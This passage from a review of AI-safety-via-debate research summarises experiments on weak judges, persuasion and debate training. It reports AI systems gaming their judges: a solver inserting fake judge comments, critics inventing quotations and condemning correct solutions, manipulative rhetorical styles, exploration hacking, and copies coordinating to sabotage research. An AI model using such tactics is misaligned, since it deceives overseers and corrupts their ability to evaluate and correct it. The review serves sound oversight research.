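| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reference sources | 63% → 70% | 61% → 60% |
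| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Knowledge of the subject | 41% → 58% | 51% → 49% |

### Does the judge just need to see the text?

When debaters can quote a text that the judge cannot read, she may get more answers right simply because the quotes show her part of it. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal point out that debate's advantage over consultancy in the story experiments weakens when the judge can read the passage (*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, 2026).

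In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had weaker AI systems judge stronger ones on tasks including mathematics, coding and logic. Debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on these tasks than in the story experiments. Carro and colleagues report that when there was no information gap, debate was little better than letting the judge answer directly. It could make the judge less accurate if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

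These results fit the process view that debate brings out and checks information but does not create it. A debate can show a judge a passage she has not seen, but it helps her less if she can already read the passage herself.

Seeing more text does not explain all of the benefit. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, human consultants quoted more new text per round than two human debaters did together (402 characters against 362). Consultancies also lasted longer, so their judges saw 5.8 per cent of the story on average, compared with 3.5 per cent in debates. Yet the consultancy judges made more mistakes, and they had nobody to quote the passages that a dishonest consultant had left out.

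Information that helps a judge can also come from a debater's own knowledge. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no hidden document, but a participant who had never heard of Concorde could learn about it from the honest debater. She couldn't check what she was told, because the researchers had told participants not to look anything up. If the dishonest debater had invented an equally specific fact, the participant would have had to rely on the honest debater to expose it, and then decide which debater to believe.

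### An adviser who lies half the time

In these three experiments, the researchers told the consultants which answer to defend, and about half the time it was a wrong one. This makes consultancy a weak baseline to compare debate against, because a judge who always believes the consultant will be right only about half the time.

Rahman and colleagues report their results separately for consultants who were right and consultants who were wrong. Combining their figures for mainstream and sceptical judges gives the following accuracies:

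| Who advised the judge | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A consultant defending the truth | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| A consultant defending a falsehood | 230 | 61% | 37% |
| Two debaters | 448 | 63% | 70% |

An honest adviser therefore helped people twice as much or more, since judges gained 22 points from one and only 7 from a debate. A dishonest adviser did about as much harm as an honest one did good. If a consultant were right with probability p, and judges responded as they did here, their accuracy would be:

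accuracy = 84p + 37(1 − p) per cent

When p is about 0.7, this equals the 70 per cent accuracy that judges reached after debates. So a consultant who was right more than 70 per cent of the time would have helped these judges more than a debate did. Many AI systems answer well over 70 per cent of ordinary questions correctly. For the human debaters in the story experiment, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 86 per cent.

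Michael and colleagues chose this baseline as a worst case of what training on human ratings may produce when the raters cannot tell true answers from false ones. A judge who knew that her adviser was honest 90 per cent of the time might reasonably prefer the adviser to a debate. But she usually does not know this, and an adviser who is honest on easy questions may lie when lying is advantageous. Adding an opponent protects the judge from a dishonest adviser, but she gets less help than she would from an honest adviser alone.

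### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues ran an experiment that avoided both problems. The judge could see the whole task and the proposed answer, and neither AI system had to defend an answer it thought was wrong. One system, the proposer, solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In consultancy, it then defended its solution to a weaker AI judge. In debate, a second copy of the proposer acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the solution. The judge had to decide whether the solution was correct, and the researchers could check the verdict automatically. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles.

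On some tasks most solutions were correct, so a judge could reach high accuracy by approving everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, a score that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. If 70 per cent of answers are right, a judge who approves them all has an accuracy of 70 per cent but a macro-F1 of 41 per cent.

They tested five pairs of stronger and weaker systems, and debate helped in three:

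| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy, in points (95% interval) | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the answer, consultancy → debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) | 100% → 100% |
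| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) | 67% → 53% |

In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objection itself. For example, a critic might name an input on which a program fails, and the judge could trace the program on that input. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. These judges also checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise what the critic said.

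The two conditions always appeared together, so the experiment cannot show whether one would be enough without the other. Five pairs are also too few to establish a general rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge. The size of the gain also depended on the judge's instructions. Without several instructions to be sceptical and to work through an example, the Qwen3.5-35B judge did better in consultancies, and the gain from debate fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

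These results support the process view more strongly than the story experiments did. The judge already had all the evidence, so any gain must have come from the critic's work on that evidence. In the three successful pairs, the judge's score after a debate was within three points of the critic's own score, so judges reached about the level of the best-informed participant. If judges had regularly done much better than any debater, that would have suggested that the exchange itself was producing knowledge.

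Changing the judge gave similar results. On the programming tasks, the larger Qwen3.5-122B had a macro-F1 of 80.5 per cent after consultancies, compared with 69.2 per cent for Qwen3.5-35B. After debates, the two judges scored almost the same, at 83.7 and 83.3 per cent. This suggests that debate helped the smaller judge find most of what the larger one could find without it.

Replacing the critic with a second adviser did not help the judges. Elasky and colleagues tested this with the two pairs of Qwen models by having two copies of a model each produce and defend a solution without seeing the other's. This made no clear difference to the larger judge's accuracy and lowered the smaller judge's. Longer debates did not help either, since a judge that read only the critic's opening statement did as well as one that also read the later replies. But nobody had instructed or trained these critics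 to mislead the judge, so replies may still help against a dishonest critic.

### AI judges that already know the answer

Carro and colleagues also showed their debates about science and technology to AI judges. Most of these judges knew the subjects well, and reading the debate changed their accuracy as follows:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
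| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma-3-4B, a small model, are statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 did no better with consultancy, after which its accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent. Even after its losses, Claude was right much more often than the human judges, who gained 16 points from the same kind of debate. Improving after a debate is therefore not enough to show that someone is a good judge, since people may improve more only because they knew so little at the start.

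Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives a judge information she lacks, and less when she has to give up a belief. A judge who already knows the answer can gain little from the honest side, and the dishonest side may still mislead her. In the experiment by Rahman and colleagues, where the debaters had reference sources, every AI judge did better after debates than after consultancies. GPT-4o was right 69.8 per cent of the time after debates, about as often as people were. It reached 78.5 per cent when the researchers told it to judge as a person with particular beliefs and demographic traits, which the debaters also knew.

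To imitate mistaken judges, Carro and colleagues told some AI judges to hold a false belief about the general topic. Under this instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the true statement 3.5 per cent of the time before the debate and 20.2 per cent after it, while GPT-5.2's rate fell from 16.7 to 5.6 per cent. These changes are hard to interpret because the judges were also told to revise their view if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that did not change may have been following the instruction to hold the false belief instead of finding the arguments weak.

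### Adding more judges

Carro and colleagues also tested whether groups of judges get more answers right after a debate. After the experiment, they sorted 216 people into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. A majority vote in these groups would have been right 43.1 per cent of the time before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident people's votes raised the figures to 45.8 and 65.3 per cent.

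Both figures in each pair use votes, so most of this rise of nearly 20 points came from the debate rather than the voting. In a similar pool of participants, people judging individually were right 61.3 per cent of the time after the debate. By that comparison, voting added only one to four points. With 72 groups, the final figure of 65.3 per cent has a margin of error of about eleven points on either side.

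Simple arithmetic shows when voting should help. If three judges are each right with probability p, and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right with this probability:

P(majority is right) = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three judges each have a 60 per cent chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, their majority vote is right 65 per cent of the time. If each has only a 40 per cent chance, the vote is right 35 per cent of the time, so voting makes a group that is usually misled even less accurate. Judges who have read the same debate may also fall for the same argument, in which case their mistakes are not independent and voting helps less.

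Confident judges were right more often, so it made sense to give them more weight. Judges who reported a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right three quarters of the time, but only 28 per cent of all judgments reached that level. A supervisor could therefore accept the confident verdicts and send the rest for further checking.

Discussing the debate with each other did not make judges more accurate. Groups of two to four talked for three to ten minutes, and their accuracy was 63.0 per cent before and 62.2 per cent after. The judges had all read the same transcript and knew little else about the subject, so they had nothing new to show each other. In the card puzzle that groups solve so well, by contrast, one member who sees the answer can prove it to the others.

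Discussion among copies of one AI system can make their answers less accurate. Carro and colleagues formed panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, giving some a true general belief and others a false one. When the panels had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent. Judges in the minority changed their answer 54 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for judges in the majority, so the panels mostly adopted the majority's answer whether or not it was correct. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent after discussion. The researchers had also given these judges different personal backgrounds, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

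### When the debaters are much stronger than the judge

Debate would matter most for AI systems that are far more capable than their supervisors. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight depends on this gap in ability, which they measured with Elo ratings, the system used in chess to predict who will win. They used four games in which a weaker system oversees a stronger one, including debate and a game about finding hidden flaws in code. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at the same gap, but success in every game fell as the system under oversight became stronger.

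A very small gap is not ideal either, because a debater who knows no more than the judge has little to tell her. Carro and colleagues suggest that their results and those of Kenton and colleagues fit a pattern in which debate works best at intermediate gaps. GPT-5.2 gained from debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters in ability, and the small open models may have been too weak to follow the arguments. But Carro and colleagues did not vary the gap directly. Their human judges also gained a great deal despite presumably being the furthest behind, though people and AI systems differ in many ways besides ability.

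Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, propose a way to make a weak judge's job easier when two AI systems disagree about an expert-level question. In their version of debate, each system has to defend its first answer to the end. In collaborative resolution, the two systems look for the crux, the premise or step on which their disagreement depends. They then examine the evidence on it, and either can adopt the other's answer. The judge sees the discussion and decides.

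Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time after collaborative resolution and 49.2 per cent after debate. Jiang and colleagues explain the advantage with a calculation that, leaving out small errors, comes to this:

accuracy = P(both systems end with the right answer) + q × P(they still disagree)

Here q is the probability that the judge picks the right answer when the systems disagree. For a very weak judge, q is about one half. In debate the systems never reach agreement, so such a judge is right about half the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that collaboration leads both systems to the right answer in 50 per cent of cases, leads both to the wrong answer in 25 per cent, and leaves them divided in the other 25 per cent. The judge is then right in 50 + 12.5, or 62.5, per cent of cases, although she is no better at judging.

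The improvement in this example comes entirely from the two systems, which are better than the judge at working out who was right. This again fits the process view, since they already had this ability and the rules of debate kept them from using it to settle the question themselves. But the judge now accepts whatever they agree on. Jiang and colleagues assume that the systems generally follow their instructions and reason reliably, and say that debate and collaboration are similarly vulnerable if a system is fundamentally dishonest. Even so, only debate rewards one system for objecting when both aim to make the judge believe the same falsehood.

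## What happens when debaters are selected or trained to win?

In most of these experiments, researchers told ordinary AI systems to argue for an answer. Under the original proposal, developers would train debaters on the judge's verdicts, which would strengthen whatever wins. Khan and colleagues found that more persuasive debaters led to more truthful answers, but their debaters could quote a story that the judge had not read. A system might instead become more persuasive by learning which mistakes its judge makes. Carro and colleagues call this judge hacking, a term from Voudouris and colleagues.

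### Persuasion without an opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI systems persuade people compared with skilled humans. Its four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a position on British policy. They then discussed it by text with a person or an AI system trying to persuade them, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics.

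The strongest human persuaders were 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions. They chose the policies themselves, were paid for about eight hours of preparation, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions 8.3 points further than the control conversations, and AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In a separate experiment on donations to charity, an AI system persuaded people to give about 15 pence more of a £1 bonus than professional fundraisers did.

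The researchers then tried to close the gap in two ways. They let 43 of the debaters practise for eight hours with the AI system that had beaten them, and they made an AI system write messages as short as a debater's, and just as slowly.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds before replying | Points behind unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
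| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | Under 1 | – |

(The first gap is 6.0 points here, not 4.6, because the table compares persuaders only with the AI systems in the same experiment.) Coaching made no statistically significant difference to the debaters. The restricted AI system tied with the coached debaters, so the AI systems' lead seems to have come from how much and how quickly they could write. The experiment changed length and speed together, so it cannot show which mattered more.

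Unrestricted AI systems made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the restricted one made about 12. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for only 75 per cent. Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether participants thought the persuader had lied or made things up.

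When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A judge usually decides straight after hearing the arguments, so the immediate effect matters more for debate.

Policy questions have no agreed right answer, so these experiments cannot show whether it is easier to persuade people of truths than of falsehoods. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions about science, logic and probability that do have right answers. Participants answered each question, discussed it with an AI system for up to five minutes, and answered again. The system was right about all, half or none of the first four questions. In some experiments, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation.

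With this feedback, participants learned which systems to trust. A system that had been right persuaded them 67 per cent of the time, and one that had been wrong persuaded them 21 per cent of the time. Without feedback, participants had no reliable way to tell the systems apart, and the one that was always wrong persuaded them 48 per cent of the time, compared with 38 per cent for the one that was always right.

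Jones and colleagues also found little advantage in arguing for the truth, and only when participants were already very confident of their answer. Without such an advantage, an adviser's success is little evidence that the adviser is right, because its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

None of these experiments tests debate, because nobody answered the persuader. A participant who heard 37 claims in 15 minutes had to find the false ones alone. An opponent with the same speed and knowledge as the persuader could have pointed out the worst of them and given Jones's participants some of the feedback they lacked. But the experiments do show two obstacles an opponent would have to overcome: an AI system can produce more claims than a person can check, and people do not become suspicious on their own when many of the claims are false.

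### Manipulative styles in a debate

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) added a second side in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*. They had AI systems write debates about four detective stories with known culprits. One side accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each side gave an account of the scene, an argument and a rebuttal, and neither could invent facts. The judges were people who had not read the story.

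The researchers then rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal in a style designed to exploit a known bias. They used four styles:

- anchoring, which relies on people giving too much weight to what they hear first
- verbosity, which adds length and a further supporting reason
- fallacies, such as a false choice between two options or a distorted version of the opponent's view
- jargon, which makes a point sound expert without adding any reasoning

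The researchers applied each style to the side accusing the culprit in some debates and to the side accusing the innocent suspect in others. There were 64 of these manipulated debates and 4 plain ones, and each of 369 people judged one debate.

Using a manipulative style raised a side's share of the verdicts by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether its answer was right or wrong. Judges chose the first speaker 67 per cent of the time when that speaker used such a style and 50 per cent of the time when the second speaker did. The average gain is half of this 17-point difference.

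| Style | Shift towards the side using it, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Verbosity | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single style had a statistically significant effect, because too few people judged each one. The study is therefore evidence that such styles work as a group, but it doesn't show which ones do.

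Liu and colleagues also screened the debates before showing them to people. Six AI systems judged each manipulated debate, and the researchers kept it only if at least one system switched towards the manipulated side and none switched away. Otherwise they had it rewritten. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already worked on at least one AI judge, and a first attempt would probably have a smaller effect. This may still be the more relevant figure for an adversary, because a debater that practises against AI judges would be selected in a similar way, and in this study the manipulations that worked on AI judges also worked on people.

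The opponent in these debates was weaker than a real one. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches but left the other side's unchanged, so the opponent was still replying to the plain version and could not point out a fallacy or ask what a piece of jargon meant. The experiment shows that merely having an opponent present does not protect a judge. It does not show how much an opponent would help if it could respond to the manipulation.

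Recognising the manipulation may help judges resist it. The 88 judges who correctly said which side was using a biased style chose that side 48 per cent of the time, while the other judges did so 63 per cent of the time. But Liu and colleagues asked about bias after the verdict, and some judges may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, compared with 46 per cent for the rest, but this may only be because careful people both notice physical evidence and judge well.

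Speaking order seemed to matter even more than style. Judges were right 63 per cent of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. However, that side always spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. With only four stories, the difference could come partly from how hard the stories were.

A jury's majority vote can magnify the effect of a trick that works on many of its members. Suppose an honest debater normally convinces 60 per cent of judges (an invented figure), and a manipulative opponent lowers this by 8.6 points to 51.4 per cent. With three judges who vote independently, the honest side's chance of winning falls from 65 to 52 per cent, a drop of about 13 points, compared with 8.6 before a single judge.

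### Training a system on a judge's verdicts

Liu and colleagues told their debaters to use manipulative styles, but debaters trained by reinforcement learning can pick up manipulation without being told to. In this kind of training, a system attempts a task many times, each attempt receives a numerical reward, and highly rewarded behaviour becomes more likely. If the reward comes from a judge's verdict, the system may learn to do the task well or to exploit the judge's errors. Exploiting errors in how reward is assigned is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are the judge's.

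With training, repeated attempts also take an adversary much less effort. The persuader in the earlier calculation had to make sixty fresh attempts for each false claim, but a system in training reuses whatever worked on earlier questions.

Early results were mixed. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on questions about stories that the judge could not see, and judges became more accurate. An earlier attempt at such training had brought no significant improvement. Arnesen and colleagues assigned the answers their debaters argued for, half of them wrong, so the experiment could not test whether training on debates would lead a system to give better answers of its own. Wen and colleagues showed that training on human feedback can encourage answers that are convincing but factually wrong.

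Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve hard competition mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which solved 67 per cent of the problems on its own. The researchers knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

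In the version without debate, the system wrote a solution and the judge decided whether the final answer was right. In the debate version, the same system also played a critic, which argued against the solution before the judge decided. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the solver, the solver received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training improved both roles at once but did not change the judge.

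Kenton and colleagues measured how well the judge told right answers from wrong ones with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN the wrong answers it rejects, FP the wrong answers it accepts, and FN the right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and one that guesses scores about 0.

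In an invented example of reward hacking, 70 of a solver's 100 answers are right. At first the judge accepts 65 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, which gives a coefficient of 0.63. Later the solver learns to sound more authoritative, and the judge accepts all 70 right answers and 25 of the 30 wrong ones. The solver's average reward rises from 0.75 to 0.95 and the judge's coefficient falls to 0.35, although the solver solves no more problems than before.

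Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's coefficient fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. The solver had learned to insert comments written as if by the judge or the critic, and about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. It also declared problems faulty and used authoritative language. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 as it checked less.

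With a critic, the judge's coefficient stayed stable for much longer and the solver's accuracy did not collapse after its peak.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge sees the solution only | 72.6% |
| Judge sees the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Training on known answers gives a rough ceiling of 77.3. Debate reached 74.7, about 45 per cent of the way from the baseline of 72.6 to that ceiling.

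The two-point gain is small, and the comparison rests on only three training runs without a critic, four with one, and one on known answers. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that debate prevented the later decline. A developer without an answer key cannot see when accuracy peaks and so does not know when to stop training.

Some of the difference could come from slower learning. In the debate runs, the researchers made each training step a quarter as large to keep the two roles stable, and only half of the practice improved the solutions. A solver that learns more slowly also takes longer to learn tricks. But both roles seem to have stopped improving about 40 per cent of the way through training, and accuracy held up afterwards, which slower learning alone would not obviously explain.

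The reward also influenced the debaters more than their instructions did. The researchers told most of their critics to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions. Early in training these critics often did so, but later they rarely conceded anything because objecting earned more reward. In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction too, because right answers were easier to defend, and accuracy rose to a similar peak.

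Cutting the set of practice problems to a fifth of its size hurt the solver's mathematics on new problems much more than it hurt the solver's ability to win the judge's approval. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's errors are similar from one question to the next, whereas each problem needs its own mathematics. If so, a system that fools the judge on even a few practice questions could learn a trick that works on many others.

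Honest debaters probably have an advantage in mathematics, because a wrong final answer usually follows from a step that someone can point to and the judge can redo. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one in subjects where calculation can't settle the question.

### Whether the critic needs training

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied the same question in 2026 without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an AI system, wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 problems and 50 critiques of each solution. The problems involved programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematical proofs. A weaker AI judge scored each solution paired with each of its critiques. The researchers could then select the solutions the judge rated highest and, separately, the critiques that lowered each solution's score most. Choosing the best of ten or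 twenty attempts imitates some of the effect of training with much less computation.

On the programming problems, selecting solutions by the judge's opinion alone raised the judge's approval but lowered the share of correct programs. Adding one unselected critique reversed that decline, and selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant further difference. A reply from the solver helped with the programs and puzzles but lowered accuracy on the formal proofs.

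This suggests that a critic is needed but doesn't have to be especially good at winning. However, Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic did no better than no critic, and they concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the solver.

Training puts more pressure on the critic than selection does. Selection can only choose from what a system already writes, so the solver in Arcadia's experiment could not learn its critic's weaknesses. During training, a solver meets the same critic many thousands of times and can learn which errors it misses. A fixed critic may therefore look adequate at first and fail later. Arcadia Alignment suggests that stronger critics might matter once the solver starts exploiting the ordinary ones. It also notes that its method treats each question separately, so the method cannot detect a trick that works across questions. In its experiment,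 the judge had to answer in a single token (roughly a word) without reasoning first, and the critics could not think privately before writing. The critics sometimes listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, and by then the judge no longer believed them.

### Critics who exploit the judge

A critic can also hack the judge. In their first runs, Kenton and colleagues set no limit on the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, and the critic soon won on almost every problem, including those the solver had got right, because length swayed the judge. The researchers concluded that training on debates will probably lead to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the players.

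At about the same time, another team trained debaters on easier competition problems and saw this happen. Its critic learned to condemn every solution, correct or not, in harsh, emotional language. When the critic spoke twice, it sometimes first agreed that the solution looked correct, then denounced it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The judge rejected more and more correct solutions.

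Even so, the solver's accuracy kept rising. This is possible because training compares attempts at the same question. Suppose the judge accepts 90 per cent of right answers and 50 per cent of wrong ones before the critic is trained, but only 30 and 10 per cent afterwards. If 80 per cent of the answers are right, the share of correct verdicts falls from 82 to 42 per cent. But a right answer is now three times as likely to be accepted as a wrong one, so the solver still does best by being right. Debate can therefore train a good solver even when the judge's verdicts are unreliable.

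According to Kenton and colleagues, the other team's solver could already do most of its problems before training, so the team had to limit how long the solver could think to leave room for improvement. When there are few real errors to find, a critic has more to gain from inventing them. The other team's critics could also write several times as much as the 150-word maximum that Kenton and colleagues set, and the team's main judge was a small model.

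Kenton and colleagues had similar trouble with a weak judge, even with a word limit. When they stopped the judge from reasoning and limited its replies to under fifty words, the critic learned to bluff. It made up quotations from the solution and falsely said that the solver had misread the question, often in bold or capital letters. Letting the solver reply raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and one critique, although the solver's replies were also full of capital letters and accusations. With the normal judge, an extra reply did not help.

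### Limits on length

Kenton and colleagues restrained the critic by penalising critiques that exceeded a word limit, set at 50, 100 or 150 words depending on the run. All three limits gave similar results. At 150 words, the critic was more aggressive and occasionally dominated, but the solver's accuracy remained stable.

Hackenburg and colleagues also removed an AI system's advantage by shortening its messages to about 55 words. Both limits reduced volume, which impresses judges whether or not the added material is true. But Hackenburg's limit only brought the AI system down to the level of champion debaters, who themselves moved opinions by eight to ten points, and it didn't make the system more accurate. The limit in the training experiment did more because the critic still had to win. Once it could no longer win by writing at length, its best remaining strategies were pointing to a real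 gap in the solution and quibbling about wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Quibbling rarely won most of the judge's votes.

A length limit can exclude true objections that take a long time to explain. A critic can point out in one sentence that a solution divides by zero, but may need a page to show that two assumptions, each reasonable where it appears, contradict each other. Kenton and colleagues limited the length of critiques and replies but not of the original solution, so a solver could in principle gain from brief mistakes that need long explanations to expose. The limit can safely be higher when the judge is less impressed by length.

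But more room may not be enough. Kenton and colleagues also used the known answers to train critics in two ways. Critics rewarded for correctly saying whether a solution was right learned to do this reasonably well, but those rewarded only when the judge reached the correct verdict improved slowly. The system could tell right solutions from wrong ones but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The researchers don't know whether the judge's verdicts were too hard to change or too erratic for the critic to learn from.

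## What else must hold before debate can be relied on to oversee AI systems?

A debate protocol can reward honesty without producing an honest system. Training may end before the debaters learn the best strategy, and a system that was honest in training may not stay honest once people use it. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show. A safety case is the argument and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular way. This one is only a sketch because much of the evidence does not exist yet.

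In an example from Buhl and colleagues, a company uses a slightly superhuman AI system to do AI research, and the danger is that the system sabotages the work, perhaps by faking data. One copy advises the researchers but cannot run any code. Another works for about 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection, doing what would take a person one or two weeks, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data centre. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers and exclude questions that involve value judgments.

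### Whether honesty wins the game

A developer needs debate because she cannot check the system's answers against the truth directly. Buhl and colleagues therefore compare the answers with the results of an imaginary procedure in which debaters produce every possible argument and counterargument and people judge every branch of the debate. The developer has to show that a real debate, which follows only one branch, gives nearly the same answers as the full procedure, and that the full procedure is nearly always right.

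The sketch relied on prover-estimator debate, which was unpublished at the time. That protocol and the later one by Li and colleagues now have proofs, but both require stable arguments, and nobody knows how many questions in AI research have such arguments.

There is less evidence for the full procedure. An experienced researcher may know which experiment is promising without being able to defend her choice step by step, so even a complete debate could miss some truths. It could also approve some falsehoods, because a debater might use a word in different senses in different sub-claims, and people who each judge a single sub-claim would not notice. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate cannot. Irving and colleagues had already worried about arguments that use concepts the judge does not understand. The judge can check that someone applied a mechanical rule correctly,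 but people seldom reason by such rules.

The human judgments also have to be accurate enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones. Buhl and colleagues suggest measuring these systematic mistakes in trial debates on questions with known answers. However, people who judge mathematics well may judge other subjects badly, and nobody knows how low the error rate has to be. According to *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Anthropic's research agenda also treats systematic human error as a weak point of debate.

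### Whether training finds the honest strategy

Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence that training would reach the honest strategy. A computer can quickly find the best strategies for games small enough to list every move in a table, but a debate in ordinary language is too large for that. An AI system may also know something only because it has seen many examples, and justifying that knowledge step by step might take an enormous argument. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on the research, adds that it is unclear how a judge should choose between two wrong answers to push a system towards the right one.

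The mathematics training by Kenton and colleagues has since provided some direct evidence. The debaters became more useful but not completely honest. Debate kept the solver's accuracy from collapsing, but the critics learned to object even to correct solutions.

A system could also prevent training from reaching the honest strategy. Training can reinforce only the strategies a system tries, so the system could keep a strategy from being reinforced by not trying it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to know about. Its reward would level off, and the developer might think training had succeeded.

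The sketch therefore requires an exploration guarantee, meaning evidence that the system is not missing much reward by leaving strategies untried. Nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to freeze one debater, Alice, and keep training her opponent. If her reward barely falls, this is some evidence that she had not been avoiding better strategies. But the result would be the same if her opponent was also avoiding better strategies.

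Buhl and colleagues still think this problem is easier than looking for hidden bad intentions, because missed reward is easier to define. A guarantee would help only if the judge rewarded the right things, since a system that explores thoroughly will find more ways to fool a bad judge.

### Whether honesty lasts, and why some errors are acceptable

A system may behave differently after training because it meets unfamiliar questions, or because it had only pretended to have the right aims. Buhl and colleagues propose never ending the training. Debate would evaluate every answer and action, and the company would update the system after every k of them. The company would have to show that it updates often enough and that the updates reach every copy.

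As an extra check, a version of the system trained for this purpose debates the final paper several times, and the company uses the paper only if it passes every time. If a false paper had an independent 10 per cent chance of passing each debate, only one in a thousand would pass three. But a paper that exploited a fixed weakness in the judge could pass all three.

Some errors will remain, because training only approximates the best strategies. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error is as harmful as it could be, and ask how many errors it would take to do serious damage. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system takes 1,000 actions per run, that 1 per cent of them are bad on average, and that sabotaging a paper takes 30 bad actions. An average run contains 10 bad actions, and if errors occur independently, fewer than one run in a million will contain 30 or more.

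The system might instead concentrate its errors. Over a hundred runs, the same 1 per cent allows 1,000 bad actions, enough to sabotage 33 papers. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for runs to coordinate, but Buhl and colleagues accept that copies of one system might coordinate without communicating, because they are so alike.

They also give a rough limit on the total harm, compared with what a fully aligned system would have done. Leaving out a constant factor, it is:

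total loss ≤ ρ × k × √T + ρ × ε × T

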